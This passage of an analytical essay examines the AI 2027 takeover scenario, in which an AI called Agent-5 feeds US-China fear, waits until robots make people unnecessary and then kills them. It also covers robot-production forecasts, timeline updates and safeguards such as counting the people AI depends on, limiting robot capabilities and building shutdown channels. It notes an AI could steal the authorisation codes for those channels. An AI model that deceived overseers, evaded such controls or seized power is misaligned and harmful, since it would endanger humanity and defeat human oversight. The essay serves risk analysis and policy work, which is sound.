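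The story doesn't give an exact date for the end of the AI's dependence on people, but it must come in 2029 or early 2030. Until then, the protective argument holds. People get high wages, new medicines and a generous basic income while they build the machines that replace them. The AI waits even after it could manage without them, because it cares a great deal about being certain to succeed. It finally acts because people are in the way of its expanding factories.

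In AI 2027, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Manufacturers shipped about 5,400 humanoids a month in the third quarter of 2026, so output would have to double seven and a half times in about 27 months, roughly twice as fast as it has recently. Denain and Rivière consider only a lower output plausible, even by the end of 2030. But they assume that people run the factories, while in AI 2027 a superintelligence directs the work and the robots are of many kinds, not all of them humanoid.

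The speed of the build-up matters less to the story than people's willingness to fund and allow it. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and the American and Chinese governments waive their usual rules because each fears the other's weapons. Agent-5 encourages that fear, but it doesn't have to steal or hide a factory. This makes the second half of the story harder to dismiss than Turchin's second step. A slower build-up would have the same result if people kept trusting the AI.

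### What the authors have changed

Kokotajlo and his coauthors have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier. In the story, an AI as good as the best human coder arrives in March 2027. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for a similar milestone, full automation of coding, was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier and estimated that real progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace. It also clarified that the forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

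If events moved at 75% of the story's pace from its publication onward, production would reach a million robots a month in early 2030, and the killing would come in early 2032. This adjustment is crude because Lifland and colleagues mostly measured progress in AI software and its effects, which is little evidence of how quickly anyone can build gearbox factories. They also found that one political prediction had failed, since China does not appear to have merged its AI projects as it does in the story. The race with China is a large part of why the story's American leaders trust Agent-5 with weapons.

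AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. In the original story, it arrived in December 2027. AI Futures Project describes the new scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

### Counting the people AI still needs

If AI's need for people is a safeguard, it makes sense to measure how much of that need remains. Cotra proposes doing this by tracking the number and skills of the people AI depends on. A fall from a million specialists to a thousand people following instructions would be an important warning, even though AI would not be self-sufficient in either case.

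She also suggests watching AIs for signs that they are trying to become more self-sufficient. She writes that a current model would do this if it tried to take over the world. An AI that secretly bought generators, spare servers and robot arms would be suspicious. But companies buy the same things for ordinary reasons, and in AI 2027 the decisive steps look like an industrial boom. People could detect the boom by counting workers, but the count wouldn't tell them who would benefit from it.

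The count could also falsely reassure officials who treated it as a measure of safety. In the AI 2027 story, it would be in the millions in December 2027, just as people lost control. It is more useful as a measure of how much people could still refuse to do, and of how long an AI could last if they refused. Chip factories and their suppliers in many countries would have to cooperate to compile it, and they may not want to reveal how they staff their plants.

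Counting would no longer help much once machines reached supremacy in all physical work, so that people only got in the way. Ajeya Cotra writes that every country would then rely on a fully automated military, and that taking over would be trivial for AI systems that wanted to. To keep some protection, a government would have to stop well short of that stage and, in particular, keep people in its armed forces who could refuse an order.

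### Limiting what robots can do

Vermeer and colleagues propose limiting the robots themselves by favouring specialised machines over general-purpose ones, requiring minimum levels of security, and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. They borrow the reasoning from computer security, where engineers leave out functions a system doesn't need so that intruders can't misuse them. Manufacturers would have to justify any capability a robot didn't need for its job.

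The limits would vary with the setting. A robot vacuum cleaner would need little regulation in a home, but the researchers would ban it from the Oval Office, where it could spy. They would prohibit civilian versions of weaponised robots with AGI in every setting. They also suggest banning operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials without people, if the benefits can't justify the extreme risk. This last proposal is directly relevant to the extinction study, because an AI would have to deceive the people in such a plant instead of just operating the equipment.

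Their security measures include safe-shutdown modes, beacons that announce a robot's location and condition, and an encrypted channel through which an authorised person can take control. An AI that obtained the authorisation codes could use the channel too.

The researchers concede that giving up capable robots would have an economic cost. A ban would also need broad agreement that it is necessary, which would be hard to get while people could see the benefits but not the danger. Regulators would need new standards, the ability to test machines, especially foreign ones, and an institution to oversee them. The researchers cite the Federal Aviation Administration as one imperfect model for such an institution.

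Specialisation would do more to limit hijacking than to keep AI dependent on people. A chip factory already runs largely on specialised machines, and thousands of different ones could do most of an industry's work. But they wouldn't cover rare or unpredictable jobs, such as assembling a lithography machine or clearing a mine after a flood. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs. A rule that discouraged such robots would therefore keep AI dependent on people for some of them, but much of the burden would fall on employers who can't find enough workers for those jobs.

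In Scientific American, Vermeer argues against shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends AI safety research and measures that would help whatever the source of the danger, including fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 reflects a different judgement about the same trade-off. Better surveillance might stop an attack that begins with a virus, but it wouldn't stop an AI that took control by giving good advice and waited for people to finish building its robots.
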